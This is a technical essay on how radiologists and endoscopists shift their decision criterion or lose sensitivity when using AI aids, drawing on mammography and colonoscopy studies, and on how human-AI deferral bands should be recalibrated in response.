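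The problem is worse when the reader and the aid find the same cases hard. In the earlier example of this, five sixths of the aid's errors fall on hard cases. A reader who never saw the aid's output would therefore be right on only 69% of the cases the aid got wrong, a d' of about 1.0 instead of 1.5. A hospital that compared its readers' usual unaided performance with their aided performance on the AI's errors would measure this difference together with the effect of the cutoffs, and might attribute the whole drop to the AI.

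Taib and colleagues avoided the second problem because the same readers judged the same cases without AI, but the first problem remains. If d' stayed constant, the fall in the hit rate from 71% to 39% means the cutoff rose by 0.83. The reader in the table raises it more, by 1.16, and that reader's hit rate falls further, from 77% to 34%. The study's readers may also have lost sensitivity on these cancers, but checking would require their false-alarm rate on healthy women whom the AI left unmarked, and the set contained only six such women.

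A shift that makes sense in a clinic could do harm in this test. Taib and colleagues chose the cases to include many AI errors. The AI found 26 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy women, so its d' on the test set was about −0.14. An AI this poor would never reach a clinic, and readers who relied on it as much as a good AI deserves were bound to do badly. The experiment therefore shows how readers respond to AI errors, but not how much harm those errors cause in a screening programme, where they are much rarer.

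False alarms also fell among the women the AI wrongly marked. Giving weight to the AI cannot explain this, because a reader who followed the marks would have called back more of these women. The cutoff rose by about 0.53 on these cases, so the readers were stricter in the second round whether the AI had missed something or marked too much. The aided round always came second, so the readers may have remembered some images or become stricter for another reason.

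The AI's low scores may also have reassured readers that an area they were already worried about was probably harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one example in which the AI marked three areas on a normal mammogram but gave them scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked an area for recall without AI, and only two did with it.

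Taib and colleagues suggest that developers set their thresholds to avoid missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. This would make the AI more lenient. The advice is reasonable if readers dismissed the marks because of what the AI displayed, but less so if they were just stricter in the second round. A more lenient AI could also slow readers down, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie.

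Kunar's experiments remove shared difficulty in a different way, because the experimenter chose at random where the software would fail. In the first, 20 students each judged 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions. One in ten mammograms contained a cancer that Kunar had inserted into a normal image. Of the 100 images with cancer, the software marked the cancer in 60, marked the wrong place in 20 and marked nothing in 20. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images. The students missed the most cancers on images with no mark, where their criterion for reporting cancer was also strictest. Because the unmarked cancers were no harder to see than the others, the extra misses must have come from the missing mark.

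In one condition, the marks appeared automatically with the image. In the other, students answered first and could then ask to see the marks, which they did on only 34% of images. Students missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared automatically (26% against 32%) but raised more false alarms (30% against 17%). By the formulas, c is about −0.06 with automatic marks and 0.24 with optional ones, which means the criterion was more lenient with automatic marks. Kunar's own analysis found the opposite.

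This is probably because Kunar calculated c separately for correct, incorrect and missing marks. A healthy image can't have a correct mark, so any d' or c for correctly marked cancers must use a false-alarm rate from another kind of image, and the result depends on which kind is used. The table above has the same problem. The raw error rates are safer to use here.

In a second experiment, students always saw the marks after giving a first answer. They missed fewer cancers than with automatic marks and raised no more false alarms, though they also got a second look at every image. Neither experiment included a condition without software, and the students had only brief training, so the results compare ways of presenting marks but don't show whether software helps radiologists.

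### What eye movements add

When a reader misses a cancer, the hit rate can't show whether they looked at it and dismissed it or never looked at it. Dismissing it suggests a stricter cutoff, while not looking means the reader gathered less evidence, which lowers sensitivity only for as long as they search that way.

When the AI missed a cancer, readers in Taib and colleagues' study made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. The average fixation also shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The abstract and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, attribute the shorter fixations to the healthy women the AI wrongly marked, whereas AuntMinnie attributes them to the missed cancers. Hall quotes Taib and colleagues as saying that eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong.

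These changes support the idea that the readers searched less thoroughly, but they are reductions of about 6% and 4%, while the hit rate fell by almost half. Readers could have failed to look at a few cancers without changing the average gaze measures much, so the averages don't rule out a search problem. It would be more informative to divide the missed cancers into those the reader looked at and those the reader didn't.

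RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports an eye-tracking study in which AI improved detection and radiologists focused more on suspicious areas. Experts may find more while searching less if the AI points them to the right place, because they spend less time on harmless tissue.

People can also search an image differently before any AI output appears. Kunar cites an experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew that software would check the image afterwards looked at less of it than people who had no software. A reader's first answer may therefore understate the skill they would show alone if they know that software will check the image next.

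### Unaided answers after months of AI use

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the AI is switched off after long use, which none of the studies above shows. It covered four Polish centres that introduced an AI for finding polyps in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

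The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate of finding an adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower than before.

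The detection rate is the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the doctor's hit rate. If that share stayed the same, the hit rate fell by about a fifth. A stricter criterion would produce that fall just as well as lower sensitivity, so we can't tell from the detection rate whether the doctors lost skill, though the fall is often described that way, including in the study's title.

To see how different the two explanations are, suppose 35.5% of patients have an adenoma and the doctors start out like the baseline reader, with a hit rate of 0.80. This gives the observed detection rate of 28.4%. For the detection rate to drop to 22.4%, the hit rate must fall to 0.63.

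| Explanation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Only the criterion changed | 0.63 | 0.04 | 2.12 | 0.73 |
| Only sensitivity changed | 0.63 | 0.22 | 1.11 | 0.22 |

Doctors who had become stricter would raise fewer than half as many false alarms as before, while doctors who had lost skill would raise twice as many. Laboratories examine the tissue that doctors remove, so hospitals could probably estimate the false-alarm rate from the share of patients whose samples contained no adenoma. The estimate would be rough because doctors also have good reasons to remove some other growths.

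A third possibility is that the doctors searched less carefully, which would lower the hit rate without changing how they judge what they see. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. If that habit continued on days without AI, telling doctors to search more slowly might undo it. The Budzyń study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the colonoscope, which is when most of the inspection takes place.

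The other results fit all three explanations. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Large growths are the easiest to see, so doctors would start missing them last, whichever change took place. The interval for advanced adenomas also includes a fall or rise of almost half.

### Objections to the Polish study

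The doctors' working conditions also changed around the time AI was introduced. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection through fatigue or lack of time. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill within three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

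The two groups of patients also differed. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the second group included more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have gone up. But the second group was also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and age mattered more than sex in their analysis. Being 60 or older multiplied the odds of detecting an adenoma by 3.6, compared with 1.8 for being male. The adjustment includes both factors but divides age only into under 60 and 60 or older. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

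Some of the fall may be regression to the mean. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, which had the largest falls. It may also apply to individual doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for roughly two thirds of the overall fall.

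Colonoscopies done with AI also had a lower detection rate (25.3%) than those done before AI was introduced (28.4%), although the difference could be due to chance. Their rate was still 2.9 percentage points higher than that of unaided colonoscopies from the same period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI lowers doctors' unaided performance, and that randomised trials therefore exaggerate its benefit when they compare aided with unaided colonoscopies from the same period. However, a busier schedule or patients with fewer adenomas would also lower both rates after AI was introduced, and the study had no comparison group without AI that could help to decide between these explanations.

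*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), accepts the fall in detection rate but interprets it as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, which is dangerous only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice without it. Another letter in the same exchange points out that the detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues replied that any loss might be greater for those lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous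 trials.

### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

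| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but the adjusted analysis shows no lasting gain. For the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with the Polish study, the interval excludes that study's estimated odds ratio of 0.69. After the AI was removed, detection rates fell for three of the six and rose for the other three.

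Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A habit of relying on AI might fade once the AI is gone, and such fading would fit a change in criterion or search better than a loss of skill. If so, the Polish result would still apply to a hospital that uses AI on only some cases, as it may with a deferral model.

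The studies also measured different outcomes, and the Norwegian one counted only polyps of at least 5 mm. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, as the steady number of advanced ones suggests, the same change in Norway could have gone unnoticed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

The Norwegian measure also doesn't require laboratory confirmation of the polyp. It can include growths that are not adenomas and small polyps whose size the doctor overestimated, so a constant rate doesn't guarantee constant skill. If 35.5% of patients have an adenoma, as in the example above, the baseline reader and the weaker reader both say yes to 35% of all patients, because the weaker reader's extra false alarms make up for the missed adenomas. Separating d' from c in Norway would also require an analysis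 of the laboratory findings.

The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a longer Japanese study in which 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% beforehand continued to improve, while the others showed no significant change. This is evidence against a general loss of unaided skill, but Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could mask a harmful effect of the AI.

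In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that doctors in the same study found more invasive cancers without AI (1.8%) than with it (0.7%), and also more adenomas with advanced cell changes. They suggest that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answers that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that the cancers averaged 2 cm across, so an aid for spotting subtle growths would hardly affect whether doctors found them. The team thinks unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation.

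Part of the gap may come from how the percentages were calculated. The number of adenomas with advanced cell changes was almost the same without AI (79) as with it (72), yet the reported shares are 4.6% and 3.0%. Those shares imply totals of about 1,700 and 2,400, which is odd for matched groups of patients. The totals would make sense if the percentages are shares of all growths found, because AI helps find more small growths, which lowers the share that are advanced. The cancer rates would still differ, but they would be closer to 1.3% and 0.7% of patients.

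### Direction of the shifts

In the table, "unknown" means that the study measured detection without a usable false-alarm rate.

| Study and participants | Comparison | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What can reader studies of radiologist use of AI models teach us*, 20 radiologists | With AI against without | Higher | More lenient |
| Lee and colleagues, 5 general radiologists | With AI against without | Higher (+0.77) | More lenient (−0.41) |
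| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, 3 radiologists | With AI against without | Higher (+0.43) | Stricter (+0.42) |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues, 30 certified screeners | With aid against without | No clear change (+0.04) | More lenient (−0.26) |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues, 30 students | With aid against without | Higher (+0.34) | More lenient (−0.33) |
| Benk and Miller, 290 lay people | With recommendation against no AI | No significant change | More lenient (−0.19 to −0.34) |
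| Taib and colleagues, 10 screening readers | With AI against without, AI's errors only | Lower (−0.31), but distorted by the choice of cases | Stricter (+0.68) |
| Kunar, 19 students | Unmarked against correctly marked cancers | Lower, but distorted in the same way | Stricter |
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors | AI off, after against before | Unknown (detection fell) | Unknown |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 13 doctors | After removal against before | Unknown (detection steady) | Unknown |
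| *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 53 doctors | AI off, over three years | Unknown (detection steady or rising) | Unknown |

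## How each change alters the best deferral rule

A deferral model should send a different set of cases to an expert whose criterion has shifted, such as one who has become more lenient, and fewer cases to an expert who has lost skill.

### The rule and its training loss

Mozannar and Sontag's rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a generalisation of Chow's rule for programs that may decline to answer. Chow's rule in effect assumes that the expert is equally accurate on every case.

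Minimising the number of errors directly is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag use a smoother loss. For a yes-or-no task their network has three outputs, "yes", "no" and "defer", which it converts into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss for one training case is

loss = −ln(share of the correct answer) − R × ln(share of "defer"),

where R is 1 if the expert answered that case correctly and 0 if not. Every case pushes up the share of its correct answer, but only cases the expert got right push up the share of "defer".

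Let p be the probability that a case is positive and q the expert's chance of being right on it. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the shares settle at p/(1 + q) for "yes", (1 − p)/(1 + q) for "no" and q/(1 + q) for "defer". Picking the largest share therefore follows the deferral rule, which picks the largest of p, 1 − p and q, because all three shares have the same denominator.

When p is 0.15, the baseline reader is right with probability q = 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.885. The network's shares are 0.08 for "yes", 0.45 for "no" and 0.47 for "defer", so it defers. For the lenient and weaker readers, q is 0.82 and 0.83, below the classifier's 0.85, but the network still defers because it calculates its shares from the image alone.

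### Deriving the band

The rule is more useful when written in terms of the expert's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F. Suppose the score p is calibrated, meaning that 15% of cases with a score of 0.15 are positive, and that H and F are the same at every score. The expert is then right with probability pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).

If p is below 0.5, the classifier answers no and is right with probability 1 − p. Deferring is better if

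pH + (1 − p)(1 − F) > 1 − p,

which simplifies to pH > (1 − p)F. The left side is the chance that the expert finds a positive case the classifier would have missed, and the right side is the chance of a new false alarm. Solving for p gives the lower edge:

p > F / (F + H).

If p is above 0.5, the classifier answers yes and is right with probability p. Deferring is better if (1 − p)(1 − F) > p(1 − H), so the false alarms the expert prevents must outnumber the new misses. This gives the upper edge:

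p < (1 − F) / [(1 − F) + (1 − H)].

The rejector should defer cases whose scores fall between the two edges. Google DeepMind (2023) illustrates its deferral system, CoDoC, with such a band, in which the AI decides cases with very low or very high scores and a clinician decides the rest.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, found that a doctor should order a test before deciding on treatment only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. This result predates deferral models, but the band above follows from it if the expert takes the place of the test and the classifier's answer takes the place of the doctor's decision without a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* notes that the same thresholds also follow from Bayes' theorem. In that derivation, a case belongs in the band if the expert's answer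 could change the decision, which means a yes would raise the probability above 0.5 and a no would lower it below 0.5.

### Unequal costs and the expert's time

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the thresholds with unequal costs and a charge for the test. Let a miss be m times as bad as a false alarm, and let r be the cost of one reading, also measured in false alarms. Translated into the terms used here, the edges are

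lower edge = (F + r) / (F + mH)

upper edge = (1 − F − r) / [(1 − F) + m(1 − H)].

The classifier must use the same costs and answer yes above 1/(1 + m) instead of above 0.5. The table uses an m of 12, the value at which the baseline reader's criterion is best for 5% prevalence, and then adds a reading cost of one twentieth of a false alarm. (As before, the results come from unrounded rates.)

| Reader | Equal costs, free reading | Miss 12 times as bad | Miss 12 times as bad, reading cost 0.05 |
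|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.11 to 0.82 | 0.010 to 0.27 | 0.015 to 0.26 |
| Lenient | 0.17 to 0.88 | 0.017 to 0.39 | 0.022 to 0.36 |
| Weaker | 0.18 to 0.75 | 0.018 to 0.20 | 0.023 to 0.19 |

A reading cost narrows the band from both sides, and a high enough cost eliminates it. When both types of error cost the same, the benefit of deferring to the expert peaks at p = 0.5, where it equals (H − F)/2. This maximum is 0.35 for the baseline reader and 0.28 for the weaker one, so deferring to the weaker reader is never worthwhile if a reading costs more than 0.28 of an error.

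Many hospitals limit the number of cases their experts read instead of putting a price on each reading. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that a cap on the share of deferred cases is equivalent to some reading cost. An operator can therefore raise the reading cost r in the formulas until deferrals fall within the limit.

### A band that slides and a band that narrows

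For a lenient reader, both edges rise, so the reader should get fewer of the cases that are probably negative and more of those that are probably positive. The classifier already labels the probable negatives as negative, and a lenient reader would add many false alarms for each extra hit. Because the classifier labels the probable positives as positive, an expert helps there only by calling some of them negative, and a lenient reader who does so is rarely missing a true positive.

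For the weaker reader the edges move towards each other, because a yes and a no from this reader both carry less information.

The difference is clearest in log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. On that scale, with equal error costs and no reading cost, the lower edge is ln(F/H) and the upper edge is ln[(1 − F)/(1 − H)].

| Reader | Lower edge | Upper edge | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.08 | 1.50 | 3.58 |
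| Lenient | −1.55 | 2.02 | 3.58 |
| Weaker | −1.54 | 1.10 | 2.64 |

The lenient reader's band has moved up by about half a unit without changing width, though the width stays this constant only near a neutral criterion. At a c of 1, it would be 4.0. A higher penalty for misses lowers both edges by ln m for every reader, so it doesn't affect how far the edges move when the reader changes.

The lower edge is almost the same for both changed readers because it depends only on the ratio F/H, which rises from 0.125 to about 0.21 in both cases. A rejector that uses only the lower edge therefore needs the same correction whichever change took place. One such system appears in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, where the AI decided an examination alone only if it was confident the examination was normal, and a radiologist read the rest.

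A hospital can also estimate this edge without finding the missed cancers, since

F/H = [(1 − confirmed share) / confirmed share] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)],

where the confirmed share is the proportion of the expert's yes answers that turn out to be right. If the scores are calibrated, their average gives the prevalence. At 5% prevalence, tests confirm 20% of the yes answers of either changed reader, which gives 4 × 0.053 = 0.21. The upper edge does require the misses.

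### The price of keeping the old band

Jitkrittum and colleagues also give a formula for the loss from using the wrong rule. Each case sent to the wrong decision-maker adds to the loss the difference between the two decision-makers' error probabilities, adjusted for any reading cost. This difference is close to zero near an edge, so moving the edge slightly does little harm. If scores are spread evenly around the edge, moving it twice as far quadruples the loss.

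The total also depends on how often each score occurs. The table below shows how many more correct answers per 1,000 cases the hospital gets by deferring, for two lists of cases, with equal error costs and free reading. In the first list, all scores from 0 to 1 are equally common, so half the cases are positive and the classifier alone gets 750 of 1,000 right. The second resembles a low-prevalence list. Its scores have density 19(1 − p)^18, so 5% of cases are positive, and the classifier alone gets 950 right.

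| Reader and band | Even scores: share deferred | Even scores: gain | Low scores: share deferred | Low scores: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, own band | 71% | +124 | 11% | +4.3 |
| Lenient, old band | 71% | +121 | 11% | −2.2 |
| Lenient, new band | 71% | +125 | 2.6% | +1.2 |
| Weaker, old band | 71% | +77 | 11% | −1.9 |
| Weaker, new band | 57% | +81 | 2.5% | +0.9 |

With even scores, keeping the old band loses about four correct answers per 1,000 for either reader. Moving the band makes the lenient reader as useful as the baseline reader was. With the weaker reader, the gain from deferral falls by 47 correct answers per 1,000, and the new band recovers only 4 of them. The other 43 are lost because the reader is less skilled, and no choice of band edges can recover them. The new band does save the expert from reading one case in seven.

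With low scores, the old band is worse than no deferral for both readers. The right band would defer only about a quarter as many cases, but it doesn't restore the full original gain, even with the lenient reader. That reader's criterion is poorly suited to low prevalence when both errors count equally, and asking the reader to be stricter would recover the rest of the gain.

Simulations of expert drift have found losses of a similar size or larger. In one by Mou and colleagues, a deferral model and a simulated moderator classified tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and the moderator's accuracy changed over each run of ten tweets. A rejector that ignored the drift scored 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points lower than one that tracked it. At any moment the moderator was equally likely to be right about every tweet, so the drift was a change in skill, and the simulation did not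 test a moderator who only became stricter.

CoDoC also seems to tolerate differences between readers. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) applied it to British mammography readers whose answers it had not been trained on. It improved the hit rate, the specificity or both for every reader, compared with that reader working alone. However, the paper did not compare this shared rule with one fitted to each reader, so the result doesn't show how much performance is lost when the band fits a reader poorly.

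### When the expert and the classifier find the same cases hard

All the bands so far assume that, given the truth, the expert's evidence is independent of the classifier's score. Among patients with cancer, for example, the radiologist must be no more likely to miss the cancer when the score is low. Kerrigan and colleagues (2021) make the same assumption in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* when they merge a person's answer with a model's, and they note that it is common in such work. Böttcher and Felder also assume independence for medical tests, but warn that real test results may be correlated.

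According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026), when people and models look at the same images, the assumption becomes less plausible as the model improves. A model that picks up more of what is in the image also picks up more of what the person sees.

Some direct evidence suggests that doctors and AI find the same cases difficult. In Konuk, Welch and colleagues' *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, 66 doctors assessed ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients. The doctors made more errors on cases where the AI was less certain, although they still did better than the AI on the least certain ones. This pattern alone doesn't disprove independence. Even if independence held, the doctors would make more errors on uncertain cases if they missed malignant tumours more often than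 they raised false alarms and a larger share of those cases were malignant. A proper check compares the doctors' hit rates and false-alarm rates at different AI scores.

Signal detection theory shows what shared difficulty does to the band. Suppose that among cases of the same kind the expert's evidence and the classifier's have a correlation of ρ, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of d'(classifier). Among cases with the same score, the expert's sensitivity is then

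[d' − ρ × d'(classifier)] / √(1 − ρ²).

If the baseline reader is paired with a classifier that has a d' of 2, and the correlation between the two is 0.5, the reader's d' among cases with the same score is 1.30, instead of 2.12 over all cases. The reader's criterion also varies with the score. If half of all cases are positive, the reader has a hit rate of 0.46 and a false-alarm rate of 0.08 at a score of 0.15, but 0.76 and 0.28 at a score of 0.75. Over all cases the rates are still 0.80 and 0.10.

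The best band in this example is 0.15 to 0.75, narrower than the 0.11 to 0.82 calculated from the overall rates. A rejector built on the overall rates would defer too many cases even though the expert had not changed. A better classifier would make the mismatch worse. If its d' rose to 3, the expert's sensitivity at a given score would fall to 0.72, so a software update can change the best band as much as a change in the expert can.

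CoDoC avoids the independence assumption. Dvijotham and colleagues start from a set of past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the truth. They sort the cases into four groups by truth and opinion, and estimate a smooth distribution of scores within each group. They then use these distributions to calculate whether the clinician or the AI does better at each score. In effect, H and F can vary with the score.

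This calculation may produce several deferral regions instead of one band. To find the limits of the approach, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed up to ten regions and fitted them directly to the test data, which makes the result look better than it would on new data. For the two strongest of five commercial tuberculosis programs, even this barely improved on the AI alone. The radiologists must have been right on some cases that these programs got wrong, but those cases could not be identified from the programs' scores.

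### When skill falls on only one kind of case

Suppose the baseline reader sees mammograms of less dense and denser breasts, and the two kinds are equally common at every score. After the AI is introduced, the reader judges the less dense ones as well as before but becomes worse at judging the denser ones.

| Cases | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Best band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less dense | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.11 to 0.82 |
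| Denser | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.24 to 0.69 |
| Both together | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.17 to 0.75 |

The overall rates are the same as the weaker reader's, so an analyst who looked only at them would conclude that skill had fallen uniformly and move the edges to about 0.17 and 0.75. With that band, some less dense cases are not deferred even though the reader is still better than the classifier on them, and some denser cases are deferred even though the reader is now worse. With evenly spread scores, keeping the old band gives 8.2 fewer correct answers per 1,000 than using separate bands, and the best single band still gives 4.1 fewer.

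More seriously, this reorders the cases by how much they benefit from deferral. Before the change, deferring a less dense case with a score of 0.15 raised the chance of a correct answer by 3.5 percentage points, and deferring a denser case with a score of 0.22 raised it by 9.8, so an expert with time for only one should have read the denser case. Now deferring the denser case lowers the chance by 1.5 points. No pair of cutoffs on the score can defer the less dense case without also deferring the denser one.

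A uniform change can reorder two cases only if they are on opposite sides of 0.5, because on the same side the case nearer 0.5 always benefits more from the expert. For example, deferring a case with a score of 0.20 gains 8 points with the baseline reader and 3 with the lenient one, while deferring a case with a score of 0.80 gains 2 and 8. H and F determine all these gains, so recalculating the edges accounts for the new order.

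Many systems skip this calculation and defer the cases on which the classifier is least confident. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works as well as the best rule if it ranks cases in the same order as the difference between the expert's and the classifier's accuracy. This condition holds if the expert is equally accurate on all cases, which under the independence assumption requires a neutral criterion. Deferring by confidence can fail badly when the expert is a specialist, which includes an expert who has lost skill on only some kinds of case. In one of their experiments, the second decision-maker was a model trained on all available pictures of dogs but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. Deferring by confidence sent it pictures without dogs, on which it did worse than the first model.

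Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated experts' accuracy depends only on time, whereas tiredness may affect hard cases more than easy ones. Their results therefore apply to changes in accuracy that are the same for easy and hard cases.

Training the classifier together with the rejector can make it harder to adjust the deferral rule if the expert later loses skill. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and a classifier too simple to learn both. The best solution is for the classifier to learn only the group on which the expert is poor and for the rejector to defer the other. In 200 simulations of a similar situation, their method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the classifier and rejector separately. But if the expert later loses skill on the deferred group, the rejector can only send those cases to a classifier that never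 learned them.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a rejector must be calibrated finely enough to separate the cases on which the expert is better from those on which the classifier is better. In the mammography example, it must use breast density as well as the score. Giving the rejector the classifier's output as an input, as Madras and colleagues did, makes this easier because the rejector doesn't have to relearn the classifier's strengths from the images.

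Experts sometimes have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's symptoms or earlier images when the model has only the current scan. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the rejector can then use only the expert's average accuracy over everything it cannot observe. Suppose a radiologist has lost skill only on patients without earlier images, and the system has no record of which patients those are. Retraining on new answers would lower the radiologist's estimated accuracy for every patient with a similar scan, including those whose scans the radiologist still reads as well as before.

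## Choosing between recalibration and retraining

Recalibration, which updates two numbers, can handle either a criterion shift or a loss of sensitivity if the change affects all cases alike. If the change affects only some cases, either type may require training a new rejector. The type of change therefore only partly determines whether to recalibrate or retrain. It matters most when correcting the expert's own performance, because instructions can restore a criterion but not a skill.

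### What a single threshold can repair

If the expert's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F are the same at every classifier score p, the expert's chance of being right is a straight line:

expert's accuracy at score p = (1 − F) + p × (H + F − 1).

For the baseline reader, this line falls from 0.90 at a score of 0 to 0.80 at a score of 1. For the lenient reader it rises from 0.81 to 0.89, and for the weaker reader it falls from 0.85 to 0.72. A criterion shift therefore changes the line's slope but barely moves its midpoint, while a uniform loss of skill lowers the whole line.

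Many deferral systems have one adjustable number, the margin by which the expert's estimated accuracy must exceed the classifier's before the system defers. Changing this margin has the same effect as raising or lowering the expert's estimated accuracy by the same amount at every score, so it can widen or narrow the range of scores on which the system defers but can't move that range up or down.

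Adjusting the global threshold is nearly enough for the weaker reader. When scores are evenly spread, the best global threshold gives a band of 0.18 to 0.76, close to the ideal 0.18 to 0.75, and recovers almost all of the four correct answers per 1,000 cases that the hospital would lose by keeping the old band. For the lenient reader, both edges need to rise, but changing a global threshold always moves them in opposite directions. If the operator raises the lower edge to the correct 0.17, the upper edge falls to 0.77 instead of rising to 0.88. The best compromise recovers only about 0.1 of the four lost answers.

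Two offsets solve the problem. The system adds one to the expert's estimated accuracy when the classifier would answer no and the other when it would answer yes. These offsets turn the baseline reader's band into the right one for each changed reader:

| Reader | Offset when the classifier would say no | Offset when the classifier would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Weaker | −0.06 | −0.07 |

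Correcting for a loss of skill therefore takes roughly one number, while correcting for a criterion shift takes two. At low prevalence, few scores come near the upper edge, so a global threshold is good enough for either.

Unequal error costs can also make a single threshold fail. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) study a system that predicts when a river is too warm for salmon. In their main scenario, a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as an expert review, and a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. If the expert is always right, the system should defer a "safe" prediction when its risk of error exceeds 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only when the risk exceeds 33%.

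The operator of this system can update the reviewer's accuracy without changing the classifier. But the method uses a single number for accuracy and assumes that the reviewer errs equally often on both kinds of day. At 50% prevalence, the lenient reader is still right 85% of the time, so this update would not change the deferral rule.

### Correcting the expert's criterion

The easiest way to correct a shifted criterion is to tell the expert to be stricter or more lenient. This requires enough test cases to show that the criterion moved, about 120 of each kind for a shift as large as the lenient reader's. But people do not always follow instructions. Ten of the 31 baggage screeners tested by Sterchi and colleagues hardly changed their answers when told to be more lenient. None of the studies of experts and AI described above tested whether an instruction can reverse a shift and keep it reversed.

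An instruction can also be a mistake, because a lower criterion may be a sensible response to a list with more positive cases, or to a loss of skill when misses are especially harmful. The hospital should measure again after a few weeks. If c has drifted back to its value before the instruction, the instruction has stopped working. If hits have fallen without a matching fall in false alarms, the expert has probably lost skill as well.

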